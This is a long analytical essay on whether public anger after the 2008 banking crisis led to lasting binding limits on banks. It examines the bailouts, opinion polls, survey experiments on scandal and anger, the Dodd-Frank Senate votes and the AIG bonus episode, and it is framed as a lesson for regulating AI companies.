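# Does public anger at an industry lead to binding limits on it? The record after 2008 and what it implies for AI

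## What happened in 2008, and when does a rule count as a binding constraint?

The financial crisis of 2008 was the worst breakdown of the banking system since the Great Depression. Governments in the United States and Europe used public money to rescue large banks, voters in many countries were furious, and politicians promised to limit bankers' pay and banks' risk-taking, size and structure. Some of those promises became rules that still affect what banks do, while others were weakened before they became law or lasted only a few years. The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that train the most capable AI models now face public hostility too, and it is an open question whether that hostility would lead to lasting safety limits.

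### The crisis and the rescues

The losses began in American housing. Lenders had made huge numbers of risky mortgages, and financial firms packaged these loans into securities, sold them to investors around the world and kept many themselves. When house prices fell, firms that held the securities or had borrowed against them lost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry.

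A bank survives losses if it has enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The big American firms had very little. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes the commission's figures: by 2007 the five major investment banks had leverage (assets compared with capital) of up to 40 to 1 by one measure. At that ratio, a firm has one dollar of capital for every forty dollars of assets, so a 2.5% fall in the value of its assets eliminates its capital. Leverage at Citigroup, a commercial bank, rose from 18 to 1 in 2000 to 32 to 1 at the end of 2007. Much of the investment banks' borrowing was also overnight, so lenders could refuse to renew it on any morning they lost confidence.

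In March 2008 its lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) helped JPMorgan Chase buy it. Lehman Brothers found no such buyer and filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, after a weekend in which officials and the heads of the major financial firms failed to arrange a private rescue. Weinberg's *Support for Specific Institutions* describes the government rescues that followed. On September 16 the Fed lent to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage-related debt and could not provide the collateral those firms were demanding. In November the government agreed to absorb unusually large losses on about $306 billion of Citigroup's assets and put another $20 billion into the bank.

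The Fed's first loan to AIG was for up to $85 billion, and the government's commitments to the company eventually reached about $182.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. AIG passed much of that money straight to the firms on the other side of its contracts. The Fed's emergency credit under the legal power it used for the AIG loan, most of it through programmes open to many firms, peaked at $710 billion in November 2008 (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Congress had created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) on October 3, with authority to spend $700 billion. Eighteen very large institutions received $208.6 billion of it almost overnight, in many cases without having to apply, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), which Congress had set up to oversee the programme.

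None of this prevented a deep recession. US unemployment rose from 5% in December 2007 to 10% in October 2009. Rich's *The Great Recession* puts the fall in output at 4.3%, the largest since the Second World War, and the fall in average home prices at about 30%. The net worth of households and nonprofit organisations dropped from about $69 trillion to $55 trillion. By the time the inquiry commission finished, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

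### Why the rescues angered people more than the losses

Polls suggest that the public's anger was directed at the rescues, though no doubt many people were also angry about losing jobs, homes and savings. In Pew Research Center's *Small Plurality Backs Bailout Plan* (2008), a survey from the last days of September, 61% of Americans said the government's plan made them angry. Their top worry was that the people responsible for the crisis would be "let off the hook": 72% were very concerned about this, as were 68% of the plan's supporters.

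Anger at the bank bailouts did not always mean opposition to them. In March 2009, 48% of the public thought it was right to spend billions on securing financial institutions, while 87% said it bothered them to bail out firms that had made poor decisions (Heimlich 2009, *Bailing out Banks*). At least a third of the public must have held both views. Bank bailouts also angered more people than the other economic grievances in the same Pew Research Center poll. They angered 48%, compared with 39% for helping homeowners who had taken on mortgages they could not afford and 37% for the growing budget deficit.

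The cost to taxpayers does not explain the difference. In its final accounting, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) put TARP's net cost at $31 billion, out of $444 billion paid out. Support for financial institutions earned the government about $9 billion overall, while help for the car industry lost about $12 billion. Yet the public came to approve of the car loans and not the bank loans. UPI (2012) reported that the share of Americans who thought the loans to General Motors and Chrysler had been mostly good for the economy rose from 37% in October 2009 to 56% in February 2012, while 52% still called the loans to banks wrong, almost unchanged since 2009. Few respondents can have known the final figures, most of which lay in the future. But the official estimate of TARP's cost had already dropped from $356 billion to $25 billion by March 2011, and opinion of the bank loans did not improve.

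Fairness explains more of the anger. Many senior managers of rescued banks kept their jobs and high salaries, and shareholders lost much of their money but not all of it. The Congressional Oversight Panel observed that this could look to the public like proof that bankers keep the profits of good years and pass their losses to taxpayers in bad ones. Meanwhile, a programme that was supposed to prevent three to four million foreclosures was on course to help only 700,000 to 800,000 homeowners. The Treasury had not required the largest banks to report how they used the rescue money. AIG, which survived only because of public loans, then paid bonuses to staff of the unit that had helped cause its near-collapse.

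Survey data on trust fit this reading. The founders of the Financial Trust Index, a regular US survey, reported in City Journal that around 80% of respondents at the end of 2008 felt less confident about investing because of how the government had intervened. Most wanted the government to regulate markets but disliked this particular intervention, and half believed that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had acted for Goldman Sachs and not for the country. *A Trust-Driven Financial Crisis* (2010), a chapter by EEAG, a group of European economists, uses the same survey to show that people trusted bankers less than they trusted banks. One would expect the reverse if they had merely feared that banks would run out of money.

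The polls cannot fully separate anger about the slump from anger about the rescues. In the same index, nearly 60% of Americans said in 2011 that they were angry about the economic situation, the highest share since the first months of the crisis, according to the Kellogg School of Management. By then emergency lending to banks was long past its peak, but unemployment was not. The slump probably kept people angry, and the rescues shaped whom they blamed.

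### How a limit is made

In the United States, turning that anger into a limit on banks usually takes four steps. First, Congress passes a statute, such as the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main US reform law after the crisis. Such a statute often does little more than instruct an agency to restrict some practice. The agency then writes the detailed, enforceable text through rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft, takes written comments from the public, and issues a final rule with its reasons. Next, government examiners apply the rule to each bank, largely in private and with considerable discretion over how strictly to enforce it. Finally, a bank or trade association can sue, and a judge may strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute or that the agency has failed to justify.

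The examiners' role mattered a great deal before 2008, though it is easy to overlook because it leaves little public trace. The inquiry commission rejected the view that regulators had lacked the power to act. The Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup, but neither did.

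In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the member governments amend and adopt it. An EU regulation then applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive takes effect in a state only once that state has written it into national law. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, drafts much of the technical detail. Supervision was national until after the European banking crisis of 2010–12, when governments handed part of it to the EU. Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) argue that this can also move the blame for a taxpayer-funded rescue away from national politicians, whom angry voters can most easily punish. In the United Kingdom, Parliament passes an Act, the Treasury fills in parts of it by secondary legislation, and two regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, write and enforce the detailed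 rules.

### Four tests for a binding constraint

Because a limit can weaken at any of these steps, the signing of a law says little about whether anyone will have to obey it. A limit is a binding constraint if the answer to each of four questions is yes:

  1. Is it in force?
  2. Does it cover the firms that caused the anger?
  3. Does it make those firms do what they would not have chosen to do?
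  4. Has it outlasted public attention and a change of government?

A law on the statute book does not count as in force if no agency has finished the detailed rules it requires. Nor does a rule count if a court has suspended it or its start date keeps being postponed.

Coverage depends on where the law draws its boundaries. Before the crisis, AIG was one of the world's largest insurers, with some $1 trillion in assets, but the federal agency overseeing the whole group was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks and had jurisdiction because AIG owned a small one. A limit can also fall on someone other than the industry. Weinberg explains that under Dodd-Frank, the Fed may make emergency loans only through programmes with broad eligibility, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. This restricts the Fed but does not require banks to do anything.

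A limit can be in force and still change nothing. Suppose a legislature, with voters still furious, forbids large banks to hold assets worth more than 25 times their capital. The rule takes effect on time, covers every large bank and carries heavy fines. A bank with $1,000 billion in assets and $60 billion in capital has leverage of just under 17 to 1. The rule requires it to have $40 billion in capital, but it already has $20 billion more than that because investors became nervous after the crisis and would not lend to a bank with less. If the other large banks are in a similar position, they all comply from the first day without changing any of their decisions.

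Suppose next that the legislature tightens the ratio to 15 to 1. The bank must now raise almost $7 billion in new capital or get rid of $100 billion in assets. If it really does either, the rule binds. But it may instead move $100 billion of loans into a separate company that it privately intends to support if they go bad. The reported ratio then meets the limit, but the risk is unchanged. Compliance and visible activity are therefore not enough to show that a rule binds. We have to compare what the firm does with what it would have done without the rule. The result can also change over time. The slack limit of 25 to 1 might start to bind ten years later, in a boom, when investors have stopped worrying and the bank would like to go to 30. This is one reason to care about a slack limit, provided it is still in force when the boom comes.

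Duration matters because public attention to an issue, which political scientists call its salience, may not last, and the salience of banking was always going to fall. In July 2013 a council of regulators created by Dodd-Frank placed AIG, the company at the centre of the public's anger, under stricter supervision by the Fed. That supervision ended in September 2017, eight months into a new administration, though the law was still intact. The limit may have lapsed because public attention had faded. But AIG had also repaid its loans, partly by selling off pieces of itself, and may no longer have needed the extra supervision. The dates alone do not show which explanation is right.

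A constraint can pass all four tests and still be bad or useless, because a rule can bind without making the system safer. In their *Dissenting Statement*, three members of the inquiry commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, disputed the majority's conclusion that stricter American rules would have averted the crisis, pointing out that a credit bubble had also grown in Europe.

### Was anger the cause?

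The statement that public anger reined in the banks contains two claims, that anger produced laws and that those laws constrained the banks. Either can be true without the other. A legislature can respond to public anger with a law that changes nothing, and a regulator can impose a binding limit without public pressure.

Most of the research on anger supports the claim about laws. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, led BANK-LASH, a project on the backlash against banks in six countries. *The political and policy consequences of the financial crisis*, CORDIS's summary of the project, reports experimental evidence that reading news stories about bank scandals markedly increased people's demand for regulation. The project also concluded that public opinion had influenced the reforms governments tried to adopt. Culpepper's *Public Anger, Business Power, and the Regulation of Finance*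 argues more narrowly that in the United States, anger seems not to have changed broad attitudes to inequality and regulation, but that it helped politicians who wanted a bill push it through a reluctant Congress. These findings don't show what banks did afterwards.

Even the claim about laws is hard to prove, because the crisis frightened regulators at the same time as it enraged voters. Officials who had just watched Lehman fail had good reason to demand more capital, and they might have done so even if the public had been calm. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compares American reform in banking and in asset management between 2008 and 2018 and attributes differences in strictness to regulators' own ideas about what regulation is for and to concerns about reputation. Public anger may still have had an effect through reputation, since a regulator whom voters blame for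 a disaster has a reputation to repair. Kus (2016), in *Dodd-Frank*, explains the form of the American law without treating anger as a main cause. In her account, the structure of lawmaking in Congress prevented a more ambitious bill, and divisions within the financial industry allowed the creation of a new consumer protection agency. The banks' opposing influence is no easier to measure. Macartney, Howarth and James (2020), in *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, criticize studies of that influence for often failing to distinguish between different kinds of power.

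There is also evidence that public anger constrained the government. In September 2010, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010) reported that anger about TARP had increasingly limited the policy choices of the Treasury, which was trying to run the rescue and the help for homeowners. This effect did not place any limits on banks.

Comparing limits that voters cared about with limits that only specialists followed can help show whether public anger or regulators' fear produced the rules. If anger did, the rules should be toughest on matters that people could see and resent, such as pay. If fear did, they should be toughest where officials saw the most danger, such as thin capital and overnight borrowing, whether or not voters were watching. The giant banks that took public money both angered the public and frightened regulators, so their record will often fit both explanations.

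## How does anger at an industry turn into a law?

Legislators and regulators write most of the rules for business while few voters are watching, and business usually gets the rules it wants. Pepper Culpepper, who led the BANK-LASH project, calls this quiet politics. He and his collaborators argue that a scandal interrupts it. Voters start paying attention to an issue they had ignored, legislators become afraid to be seen siding with the industry, and someone with a proposal ready gets the chance to make it law. Their main example from banking is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The evidence that scandals change what voters want is fairly strong, but there is less evidence that this change led Congress to pass the act.

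### Why business usually wins

Culpepper developed the idea in a book on an obscure subject, the rules on hostile takeovers (buying a company against its managers' wishes) in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, the four countries had very different rules, but which parties were in power did not explain the differences. The rules differed because the managers of large firms wanted different things, and in every country the rules they preferred won, often against strong political opposition.

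Managers' two main advantages were their ability to lobby and the deference of legislators and journalists, who treated them as the experts on how companies work. This deference often gave them seats on the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997 a Dutch committee under a former chief executive drew up a voluntary code of corporate governance. Listed companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had representatives on the committee, but unions did not. Dutch firms then ignored the code's forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that the managers kept their defences against takeovers, which was what they most wanted.

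These advantages shrink once voters care about an issue. Culpepper's main finding, in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When an issue is salient, politicians can gain votes by taking a position on it and journalists have a reason to learn the technical details, so managers are no longer the only people who understand the subject.

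Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that the public has limited attention and can therefore discipline business on only a few issues at a time. Torben Iversen and David Soskice hold that decisive voters, not business lobbies, set the course of economic policy in rich democracies, while Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson hold that concentrated wealth defeats nearly all opposition. Culpepper falls between them, arguing that the outcome depends on whether the public is paying attention. This theory can easily become circular, because whenever business loses, one can say that attention must have been high. A fair test has to measure attention separately from the outcome.

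Business can still win when the public is paying attention. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, business associations said it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The press picked up the claim, which helped turn opinion against the tax. But attention can divide an industry. Culpepper cites Scott James's research on Britain, where the large banks stopped defending their common interests once it was clear that the government would impose structural reform. Each bank then fought over the problems the reform posed for its own structure.

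### What a scandal changes

Political scientists call bank regulation a hard issue because it is technical and unfamiliar, and the parties give voters few clear signals about it. *Banklash* (Culpepper, Jung and Lee, 2024) surveyed six countries and found that in each, at least 40% of respondents said they understood the important questions about finance and banking only slightly well or not at all well.

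Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard and Culpepper's co-author, says in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that a scandal has two effects on such an issue. First, it simplifies the issue. Few voters could say what rules should govern an investment bank that bets against the products it sells, but most could say whether a bank did wrong by selling its clients something its own staff called rubbish. Second, it shows people who were privately resentful that many others are angry too, and politicians discover this at the same time. Lee uses the political scientist V. O. Key's term *latent opinion* for views that people hold but have not yet acted on. Politicians can read ordinary polls, but they get nervous because they cannot predict how people will act once something stirs up latent opinion. They may then vote for a bill, or stop blocking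 one, even if they still don't like it.

Nervous legislators still need a bill to vote on. Culpepper told Grossmann that public opinion creates an opportunity to pass a law, but somebody has to push a proposal through. These policy entrepreneurs may work inside government, like a senator who can subpoena documents, or outside it, like a campaigner who spends years suing companies. In Culpepper's view, the successful ones were all tenacious, since they lost many battles before they won one.

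Because the chance to legislate comes suddenly, the proposal that passes is likely to be one that somebody had already written, perhaps for another problem. The legal scholar Roberta Romano accepts that public outrage produces laws but thinks they are seriously flawed. As Culpepper, Jung and Lee summarise her work, she sees it as an iron law that Congress regulates finance quickly after scandals and crises, with too little information, and that interest groups offer it "off-the-rack" solutions. If she is right, anger helps determine whether a law passes, but its content depends largely on who had a draft ready.

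### The Banklash experiments

This account assumes that a scandal changes what people want. To test this, Culpepper and colleagues ran survey experiments in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Between January and March 2020, they asked 27,673 people about their backgrounds and opinions. About 17,500 of them returned for the main experiment, which ran from February to May. Each person read one mock news article and then answered questions about regulating banks. The researchers assigned the articles at random, so they could attribute differences in the average answers to the articles.

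They adapted the text from real reporting on real scandals and used one bank in each country, such as Wells Fargo in the United States and Deutsche Bank in Germany. A control group read about the ordinary business of a company that was not a bank, such as Office Depot. Five versions of the article told of the scandal:

| Version | What the article contained | Rise in support for regulation, in points |
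|---|---|---|
| Plain | What the bank had done | 0.10 |
| Left party | The same scandal, with comments from a left-wing party | 0.10 |
| Right party | The same scandal, with comments from a right-wing party | 0.13 |
| Capture | The same scandal, with banks' hold over government, including officials who move to jobs in banks | 0.12 |
| Victim | The same scandal, told through one victim's experience | 0.11 |

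The researchers measured support on a scale from 1 to 5, which they built from six statements. In substance, respondents had to say:

  1. whether executives should face jail for excessive risks that endanger jobs and the economy;
  2. whether government should regulate the size of bonuses;
  3. whether heavy regulation would do harm by reducing credit;
  4. whether government should crack down on big banks' use of tax loopholes;
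  5. whether it is acceptable for former officials to become executives of banks they used to regulate;
  6. whether regulators should have more power to punish banks that take advantage of consumers.

The experiments measured how much people wanted to punish and restrain banks in ways that are easy to picture. They did not cover capital or overnight borrowing, the weaknesses that brought down the investment banks in 2008. A reader who wanted executives jailed after reading about Wells Fargo may have had no opinion about leverage.

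All five effects were statistically significant and were between 13% and 17% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. A rise of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten moved up a full point and the other nine did not move. That is small, but it came from a single article. For comparison, people who trusted banks one point less on a nine-point scale were 0.16 points more in favour of regulation. An upbeat article about a bank and its chief executive had no significant effect in the other direction.

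The differences between the five versions were too small to distinguish from chance, so the stories about victims worked no better than the plain ones. Lee told Grossmann he had expected the victims' stories to be much more powerful, partly because of his years as a political organiser. Including comments from a right-wing party did not weaken the effect, which fits the researchers' view that the main parties had not yet divided over bank regulation.

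Across all the scandal stories combined, support rose significantly in Australia, France, Germany and the United States. It also rose in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but by too little to rule out chance. This does not show that the stories had no effect there, because the results in those two countries did not differ significantly from those in the other four.

Between August and October 2020 the team repeated the test with a different bank and a different scandal in each country, using only the capture version. Across all six countries support rose by 0.06 points, about half as much as in the first round. This time the effect was significant in Australia, France and the United Kingdom but not in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. The researchers attribute the American result to the heated weeks before the presidential election and the German one to the particular article they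 used, though they arrived at both explanations after seeing the results. Switzerland was the only country with no significant overall effect in either round. The Swiss also trusted big banks more than people elsewhere did, so there may have been less resentment for the stories to stir up.

### Is it anger that does the work?

People might want more regulation after reading about a scandal because they are angry, or because they have learned something about banks. CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, the project's final report to its European funder, states that anger "mediates" the effect in the bank experiments, meaning that reading about a scandal increased support for regulation by making people angry.

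In a later experiment, *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) gave 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States either a neutral business article or one about Facebook's 2018 data scandal. The scandal article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger went with 0.144 points more support for regulating technology companies. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect through anger of about 0.23 points, more than 99% of the article's total effect on support. The article also raised the issue's salience, increasing its personal importance to people by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The effect on support for regulation was weaker among people who were already angry at technology companies (0.13 points) than among those who were not (0.32), which suggests that scandals work mainly by making new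 people angry.

The 99% figure is probably too high. The researchers could randomly assign the articles but not readers' anger. If an article also taught readers something, and those who learned most became angriest, the calculation would attribute the effect of that learning to anger. The team had looked for signs of learning in the bank experiments. The data were inconclusive, but they suggested that the articles gave people new information more than they reminded them of what they already thought.

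An earlier Australian study shows that anger is not always enough to change what people want from government. *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, by Culpepper and Lee, tested three articles in December 2018, a year after the government appointed a Royal Commission on misconduct in banking. One was about victims and ended with a call to break up the big banks, one was about weak regulators and ended with a call for tougher action, including jail, and one combined the two and blamed both parties for a captured system. All three made readers angry and disgusted. The first two, which the researchers had expected to be the strongest, did not change what people wanted the government to do. The combined article did, but only among people who did not identify with a party. Perhaps a year of headlines had already persuaded everyone whom such stories could persuade.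 Angry readers may also need to believe that the proposed remedy is not one party's project.

Another weakness of survey experiments is that participants read an article they did not choose and give their opinion straight afterwards. Outside an experiment, people choose their news. In *Media effects revisited*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler studied the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and found that partisan media blamed different things for it. The articles that people saw in daily life affected their opinions differently from the articles that the researchers assigned. People may also hold an opinion without acting on it. The Facebook article made people in Germany and the United States more likely to say that they would sign petitions, protest or contact their representatives, which is easier than doing it, but it had no significant effect on this in France or the United Kingdom.

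Above all, no experiment of this kind can show that opinion changed policy. The project's own country studies illustrate the problem. CORDIS reports that the most significant reforms took place in the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, the countries with a reputation for having the most powerful banks. Two of the three are the countries where scandal stories had no significant effect in the main experiment. The surveys took place a decade after most of the reforms, so this mismatch does not refute the theory. But we can't infer how much a government will do from how strongly its public reacts. To judge that, we need to look at what legislators did when a scandal broke.

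### The Goldman Sachs hearing

By April 2010, nineteen months after Lehman Brothers failed, the House of Representatives had passed a reform bill but the Senate had not. Culpepper told Grossmann that the public's focused anger had partly faded by then and that somebody had to revive it. The obstacle in the Senate was the filibuster. Republicans held 41 of the 100 seats, exactly the number needed to stop a bill by refusing to let debate on it begin or end.

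Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan, chaired the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which could subpoena documents. The subcommittee held four hearings in April 2010, which Levin described as the culmination of nearly a year and a half of work (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010). According to the subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the first three dealt with Washington Mutual's risky mortgages, the regulators who had supervised that bank, and the credit rating agencies. The fourth, on April 27, was about Goldman Sachs. Levin charged that in 2007 Goldman had bet against the housing market while aggressively selling housing investments to its own clients (eNewsPF, April 28, 2010).

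This kind of conflict of interest is hard to explain to anyone outside finance, and Levin used the bank's own emails to explain it. According to Culpepper, Goldman handed over two million of them, assuming that nobody would get through them all, but the subcommittee's staff did. They found employees discussing products such as Timberwolf, a security that Goldman had assembled from risky mortgage debt and was selling to clients, and calling one sale a "shitty deal". Levin repeated the phrase at the hearing. He asked David Viniar, the chief financial officer, whether he felt anything when he heard that his employees had written such things. "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email," Viniar answered, as Prospect quotes him. The Nation's *Goldman on the Stand* singled out this exchange as the decisive moment.

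Goldman's defence was that its clients were experienced investors who could judge a risk for themselves. This was a serious argument, and the emails did not prove that the bank had broken the law, but it was poorly suited to television. The hearing lasted nearly eleven hours, according to PBS NewsHour's *Live-blogging the Goldman Hearing* (2010), and both sides knew that the reform bill was at stake. In *Opening Statement of Senator Tom Coburn* (2010), the Republican senator called the hearing particularly important because the Senate was considering financial reform that week. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Goldman's executives strongly resisted becoming "Exhibit A" in the Democrats' campaign for the bill.

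Republicans blocked debate on the bill on Monday, the day before the hearing, and again on Tuesday. On Wednesday they blocked it a third time, in a vote of 56 to 42 that left the bill four votes short, Courthouse News reported. That evening they let debate begin, and Dodd-Frank became law within three months.

Culpepper says Republicans still thought the bill interfered too much in markets but did not want to go on television and defend Goldman Sachs. He and Lee write in their 2026 book, quoted in Prospect, that "no-one in Congress changed their minds on the substance". Culpepper says the bill's text on proprietary trading, a bank's trading for its own profit, also became much more aggressive in the Senate, and that Levin had a part in this. Levin was thus a policy entrepreneur in two ways, first reviving the anger and then working on the rule that it helped to pass.

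Culpepper and Lee show in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that Goldman and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, became the face of finance in the American media during the hearings. To test whether this coverage could have had the effect they attribute to it, they ran an online survey experiment in 2016. Some people read articles about Blankfein's personal attributes and Goldman's deal-making, while others read articles about Goldman and the regulation of conflicts of interest. Compared with a control group, those who read about Blankfein felt more negative, wanted more regulation of markets and put more of the blame for the crisis on banks. Since victims' stories had only weak effects in the Banklash experiments, this suggests that a recognisable culprit moves opinion more than a sympathetic victim, though no single experiment compared the two directly. The readers in 2016 also knew how the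 crisis had turned out and what Congress had done about it, so their reactions are only a rough guide to those of viewers in 2010.

### Would the Democrats have passed the law anyway?

In April 2010 the Democrats held the presidency, the House and 59 seats in the Senate. A sceptic could say that they would have passed a banking law whatever happened at Levin's hearing, and that if public anger mattered, it did so through the 2008 election.

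The Senate votes do not support this. With 59 seats, the Democrats were one short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and they were not united. On the Monday, Ben Nelson of Nebraska voted with the Republicans, according to American Banker's *GOP Shifts Focus in Opposition to Reg Reform Bill*. Three weeks later the bill nearly stalled again when two liberal Democrats joined the Republicans in refusing to end the debate. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the leadership won the repeat vote on May 20 by 60 to 40 after it gained a third Republican, Scott Brown of Massachusetts. Only 57 of the 60 votes needed came from the Democratic side, so the law would not have passed in that form without Republican help.

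It is harder to say why the Republicans let the debate begin, because they gave different reasons. Mitch McConnell, their leader, said that negotiations with the Democrats were going nowhere and he was ready to debate the bill, according to The Washington Times (2010). But in Roll Call's *Financial Reform Debate to Begin After GOP Relents* (2010), Richard Shelby, who had negotiated for the Republicans, said that some of his main concerns had been met. Dye (2010), in *Senate GOP Relents On Finance Bill Filibuster*, wrote that the two sides had reached a deal on the funds for closing down failing firms, which opened the way to debate. On this reading, the Republicans held out until they got a concession, as in ordinary bargaining.

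After the third vote, Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, told reporters that she would vote to proceed. Agri-Pulse's *Deadlock over* reported that McConnell yielded because of this and because two more Republicans may have privately told him the same. Collins broke with her party the day after the Goldman hearing, as Culpepper's theory would predict, but she might have given way without Levin's emails. Democrats had been calling a vote every day that week to put pressure on Republicans, as Newsday's *Senate agrees to start financial rules debate* described, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Goldman for fraud on April 16. But daily votes only put pressure on senators who expect voters to punish them for siding with banks, so the tactic depended on public anger even if the hearing added little.

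Republicans used the same anger against the bill. The draft contained a $50 billion fund for dealing with failing financial firms. In a speech in the Congressional Record, one opponent called this a "bailout fund" and complained that Democrats would not drop it unless Republicans gave something up in return. The attack was effective because the public hated bailouts, and Democrats made concessions on the fund in the week of the hearing. Anger at the rescues helped get the bill to the floor, but it also helped opponents change it.

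Without a hostile public behind them, the Democrats in Congress would probably still have passed some banking law, but later or with more concessions to win over the last few senators. Their majorities also don't explain why the law went no further. The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?*, a review of three books, asks why the Democrats did so little to change Wall Street, and notes that Barack Obama gave senior economic posts to people who had advised Bill Clinton to support deregulation. Kus's account, in which the structure of lawmaking in Congress held back a more ambitious bill, fits the narrow votes of May 2010 better than one in which a determined majority got what it wanted.

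### How long did the anger last?

Hostility to banks lasted for at least a decade. In May 2017 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, found that Wall Street had a net favourable rating of 21%, below Congress at 23% and used-car dealers at 26%. *A decade after the 2008 crisis* (Langford, 2018) reports this and cites an American Enterprise Institute review of many years of polls, which found that approval of financial firms, their managers and their regulators was still below its pre-crisis lows. By then share prices had long since recovered and unemployment was close to its lowest level since 1969, so the slump cannot have kept the resentment going.

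Poll results depend on how the question describes the industry. Lake (2018), in *Voter Attitudes About the Economy and Financial Services*, a presentation of polling on American voters, found that more people viewed "the financial industry" favourably than unfavourably. But "Wall Street banks" were unpopular with nearly every group, including voters in districts likely to elect Republicans, and naming Goldman Sachs or Wells Fargo made opinions even worse. Voters were hostile to particular firms and to the kind of bank that had been rescued.

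People outside the United States were angry at banks too. In the first Banklash survey, in early 2020, more people felt cold than warm towards bankers in all six countries surveyed. When asked how much they trusted big banks on a scale from 1 to 9, people in every country but Switzerland chose 1, the lowest score, more often than any other answer.

These polls measure dislike and distrust, which are steadier than anger and do not depend on following the news. Attention to bank regulation was less steady. The BANK-LASH team analysed press coverage of banks from 2007 to 2018 and found that articles about regulation at first appeared alongside those about the crisis and the bailouts. From 2012, according to CORDIS, coverage of regulation rose and fell with coverage of new scandals. Between scandals, bank regulation again became a subject for specialists, although voters disliked the banks as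 much as ever.

Lasting dislike of an industry can still deter politicians. When Congress relaxed parts of Dodd-Frank in 2018, neither of the two main changes benefited the six biggest banks. Langford attributes this to taxpayers' continuing resentment, while lawmakers said they had set out to help community and regional banks. Voters would have found it hard to defend the law in detail, since Lake found that year that Dodd-Frank was still largely undefined in their minds.

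## Did the anger limit what bankers are paid?

Public anger mostly did not lead to binding limits on bankers' pay, even though limits seemed most likely on something so visible. In the United States, the limits on rescued firms were temporary, and regulators have never finished the permanent rule that Congress ordered in 2010. The European Union capped bonuses, and banks responded by raising fixed pay. The strictest limit came from Israel, where the government had not needed to rescue a large bank in 2008.

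### The AIG bonuses

In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to more than 400 people, many of them in Financial Products, the unit behind its near-collapse. AIG had promised the money in 2008 to keep these employees while they wound the unit down, and another $236 million was due in 2010 under the same contracts, PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported. Congress had restricted bonuses at rescued firms a month earlier but exempted payments that existing contracts required. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner said his staff had feared that courts would strike down a ban on those payments, according to Insurance Journal.

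Protesters marched in several cities, and AIG employees received threats. On March 19, within days of the news, the House voted 328 to 93 for a 90% tax on bonuses paid to people with incomes above $250,000 at companies that had received at least $5 billion in federal aid. A trader with a $1 million bonus would have kept about $100,000. Some members doubted that the tax was constitutional, but constituents had told them to "do something and do something right now", Chellie Pingree, a Democrat from Maine, said in The Washington Times (2009). ProPublica's *House Vote 143* shows that Republicans split almost evenly, 85 for the tax and 87 against. This fits Culpepper's theory that politicians abandon business when the public is paying close attention to an issue.

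The tax never became law. Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, blocked an early attempt to pass the Senate's version, a 70% tax, and asked for hearings first. Senators later replaced the entire text of the House bill, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 228* lists it as a bill giving $26 billion in aid to teachers.

Pressure on the employees achieved more. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, subpoenaed the names of the recipients, who then had reason to fear publicity. In late March, PropertyCasualty360's *Feds Seek Power to Regulate Insurers Like AIG* (2009) reported that they had returned at least $50 million. That October, The Washington Times (2009) reported that an audit by TARP's special inspector general had found that employees had pledged $45 million but repaid only a little more than $19 million. Kenneth Feinberg, whom the Treasury had appointed to oversee pay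 at the rescued firms, later said that AIG had recovered the full $45 million, according to Insurance Times' *Cuts to staff bonuses achieved US government-set target*. Even with that recovery, employees kept almost three-quarters of the bonus money.

The tax fails the first of the four tests because it never took effect. The campaign against the recipients changed what some of them did, but it depended on sustained attention and did not limit later bonuses.

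### Pay limits at the rescued firms

Congress included some pay limits in TARP from the start. SIGTARP's *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation* (2012), an audit by the same inspector general, reports that several large recipients nevertheless paid billions of dollars in bonuses for 2008. The law of February 2009 then tightened the rules. It limited bonuses for the most senior or best-paid employees to a third of their total pay, and required firms to pay those bonuses in shares that employees could not fully cash in until the firm had repaid the government.

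As Special Master, Feinberg set the pay of the top 25 employees at each of the seven companies that had received exceptional help. These were AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler and the two carmakers' finance companies. In his first decisions, in October 2009, he cut the employees' cash pay by about 90% on average and their total pay by about half.

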